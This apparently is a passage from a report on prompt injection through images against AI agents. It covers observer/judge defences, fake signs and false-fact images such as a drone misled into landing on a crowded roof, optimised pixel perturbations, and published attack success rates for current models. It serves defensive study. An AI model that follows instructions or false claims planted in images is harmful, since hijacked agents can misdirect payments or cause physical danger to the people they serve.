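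Automatic review can reduce the number of questions. Tenten reports that in OpenAI's internal test of computer use, a feature called Auto-Review cut unintended behaviour from 22.0% to 4.3% on the model Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% on GPT-6 Astra. The test measured unintended behaviour in general, not resistance to image attacks. A reviewer that looks at the same manipulated screenshot might make the same mistake as the agent.

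#### Keeping the image away from the tools

A developer can also have a model without tools read the image and pass its output to a separate component that has tools but never receives the image. That output should be as narrow as the job allows, such as a number for the total on a receipt, because a free-text description could carry the attacker's instruction to the second component.

A narrow output limits an attacker to choosing a wrong value. Ordinary software can check that a total is a positive number below a limit, but it can't detect that the receipt showed 40 and the reader reported 400. The separation is also impractical for an agent that operates a computer, because the agent has to see the screen to decide where to click.

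### Agents that have to obey signs

Removing all text from images would stop attacks that use planted signs, but it would also make a robot miss a warning about wet paint and a car miss a road closure. Chang and colleagues studied this conflict in April 2026 and called it "trust boundary confusion". The same words can be a valid direction around a roadblock, part of an unrelated advertisement, or an instruction that leads the car off a cliff.

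Chang and colleagues' main test used 250 cases of image editing and 100 of household robots handling objects. Each case paired a user's request with an image that had a line of text on it. Some lines were legitimate, such as a copyright warning or a notice that an appliance was out of order. Others were meant to replace the user's task or make it harmful. The researchers measured whether the agent's plan was closer to the user's request or to the text.

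All seven models read well enough in a separate test to be compared, but they rarely used the signs they could read. GPT-5 followed legitimate text in only 3.7% of cases, which made it almost immune to planted instructions but also unsafe around real warnings.

Their defence divides the decision into steps. An observer lists all the text and symbols in the image. A judge compares the list with the user's request and a set of rules for the domain, then decides whether the text is a legitimate constraint or an attempt to take over the task. The agent finally plans its actions according to that decision. The table shows how often each model followed the text in the image:

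| Model | Planted, no defence | Planted, with defence | Legitimate, no defence | Legitimate, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

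A filter that removed every image instruction brought both rates to zero on GPT-4o. The new defence therefore mostly improves usefulness, since few models followed the planted text in the first place.

Both components were necessary. With only the observer, Gemini followed planted text in 36.0% of cases instead of 5.5%, and Claude in 29.1% instead of 11.5%. Writing out the sign's words apparently gave them more weight in the plan. With only the judge, Gemini and Claude almost never followed legitimate text.

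The defence did much worse against optimised noise. When the attacker used model weights to compute perturbations of up to 16 steps, between 34% and 56% of attacks succeeded, compared with 85% to 94% without the defence. Chang and colleagues say the design provides certified robustness against bounded noise, but these results show that any such guarantee does not cover perturbations of this size. JPEG compression alone did far better in the same test, though against an attacker who had barely prepared for it.

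Readable text is harder to defend against. When the judge accepts a sign as legitimate, the system sets aside the user's request and plans from the sign alone, so someone could stop the vehicle with a convincing false "Road closed" sign. The picture doesn't show who put the sign there, and a human driver would probably stop too. Chang and colleagues leave the problem of signs that imitate authority to future work. Their method also needs three model calls instead of one, which is a serious delay for a moving car.

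### Images that corrupt a fact

Some attacks contain no command for a judge or filter to find, only false information relevant to the model's decision. In one of Chang and colleagues' demonstrations, a drone had to choose a roof for an emergency landing, and a sign on a crowded roof falsely said it was safe to land there. The model, Qwen, chose that roof.

The divided system chose another roof because the observer could also see the people. This defence works when the rest of the image contradicts the false claim. Nothing else in an invoice contradicts a false account number, and a system allowed to pay invoices will be allowed to pay that one.

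Adversarial training can help if a small perturbation causes the model to report a false fact. But if the false value is plainly readable in the image the model receives, even a perfectly accurate model will report it. The developer then needs a source that the attacker does not control. A payment program can compare the account number with the supplier's existing record, and a drone can use a distance sensor. If no such source exists, an agent should not take an irreversible step based on one image.

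### What tests of current models measure

AI companies now publish prompt injection results, usually in the system cards for new models. The figures have improved quickly. VentureBeat reports the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 followed in July, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* summarises its results. Cross (2026) reports the result for OpenAI's model in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

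| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
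| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.9% |

Attackers succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Without safeguards, they succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases within 200 attempts. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, success would have been practically certain. Attacks must therefore have failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded easily in others. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, so a result for one setting doesn't carry over to another.

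Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but a true success rate of about 2.3% on similar scenarios would still produce it 5% of the time. About one in 35 test attacks (2.9%) worked against GPT-6 Sol, while its failure rate for direct injection, where the instruction arrives in the user's own message, was 0.01%. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), by the news site TechRepublic, describes the same gap for an earlier OpenAI model.

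Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that benchmarks with predefined, non-adaptive attacks create a false sense of security. His company, Gray Swan, runs public competitions in which people keep changing their attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on one in which the agents handled emails, documents and code repositories. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing, and that at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

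PromptArmor, another security company, uses long office tasks in its benchmark *FrontierBreach*, which it describes as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Both companies sell security services and so benefit from finding weaknesses, while model developers benefit from low attack success rates.

The rates in the table measure resistance to instructions in material such as web pages and tool results, and none is for optimised pixels. The Decoder's example is hidden text on a web page. A model can become very good at ignoring instructions it reads and still be easy to mislead about what a picture shows. Shahgir and colleagues' transfer attacks, for example, often made recent models from the same companies misdescribe pictures.
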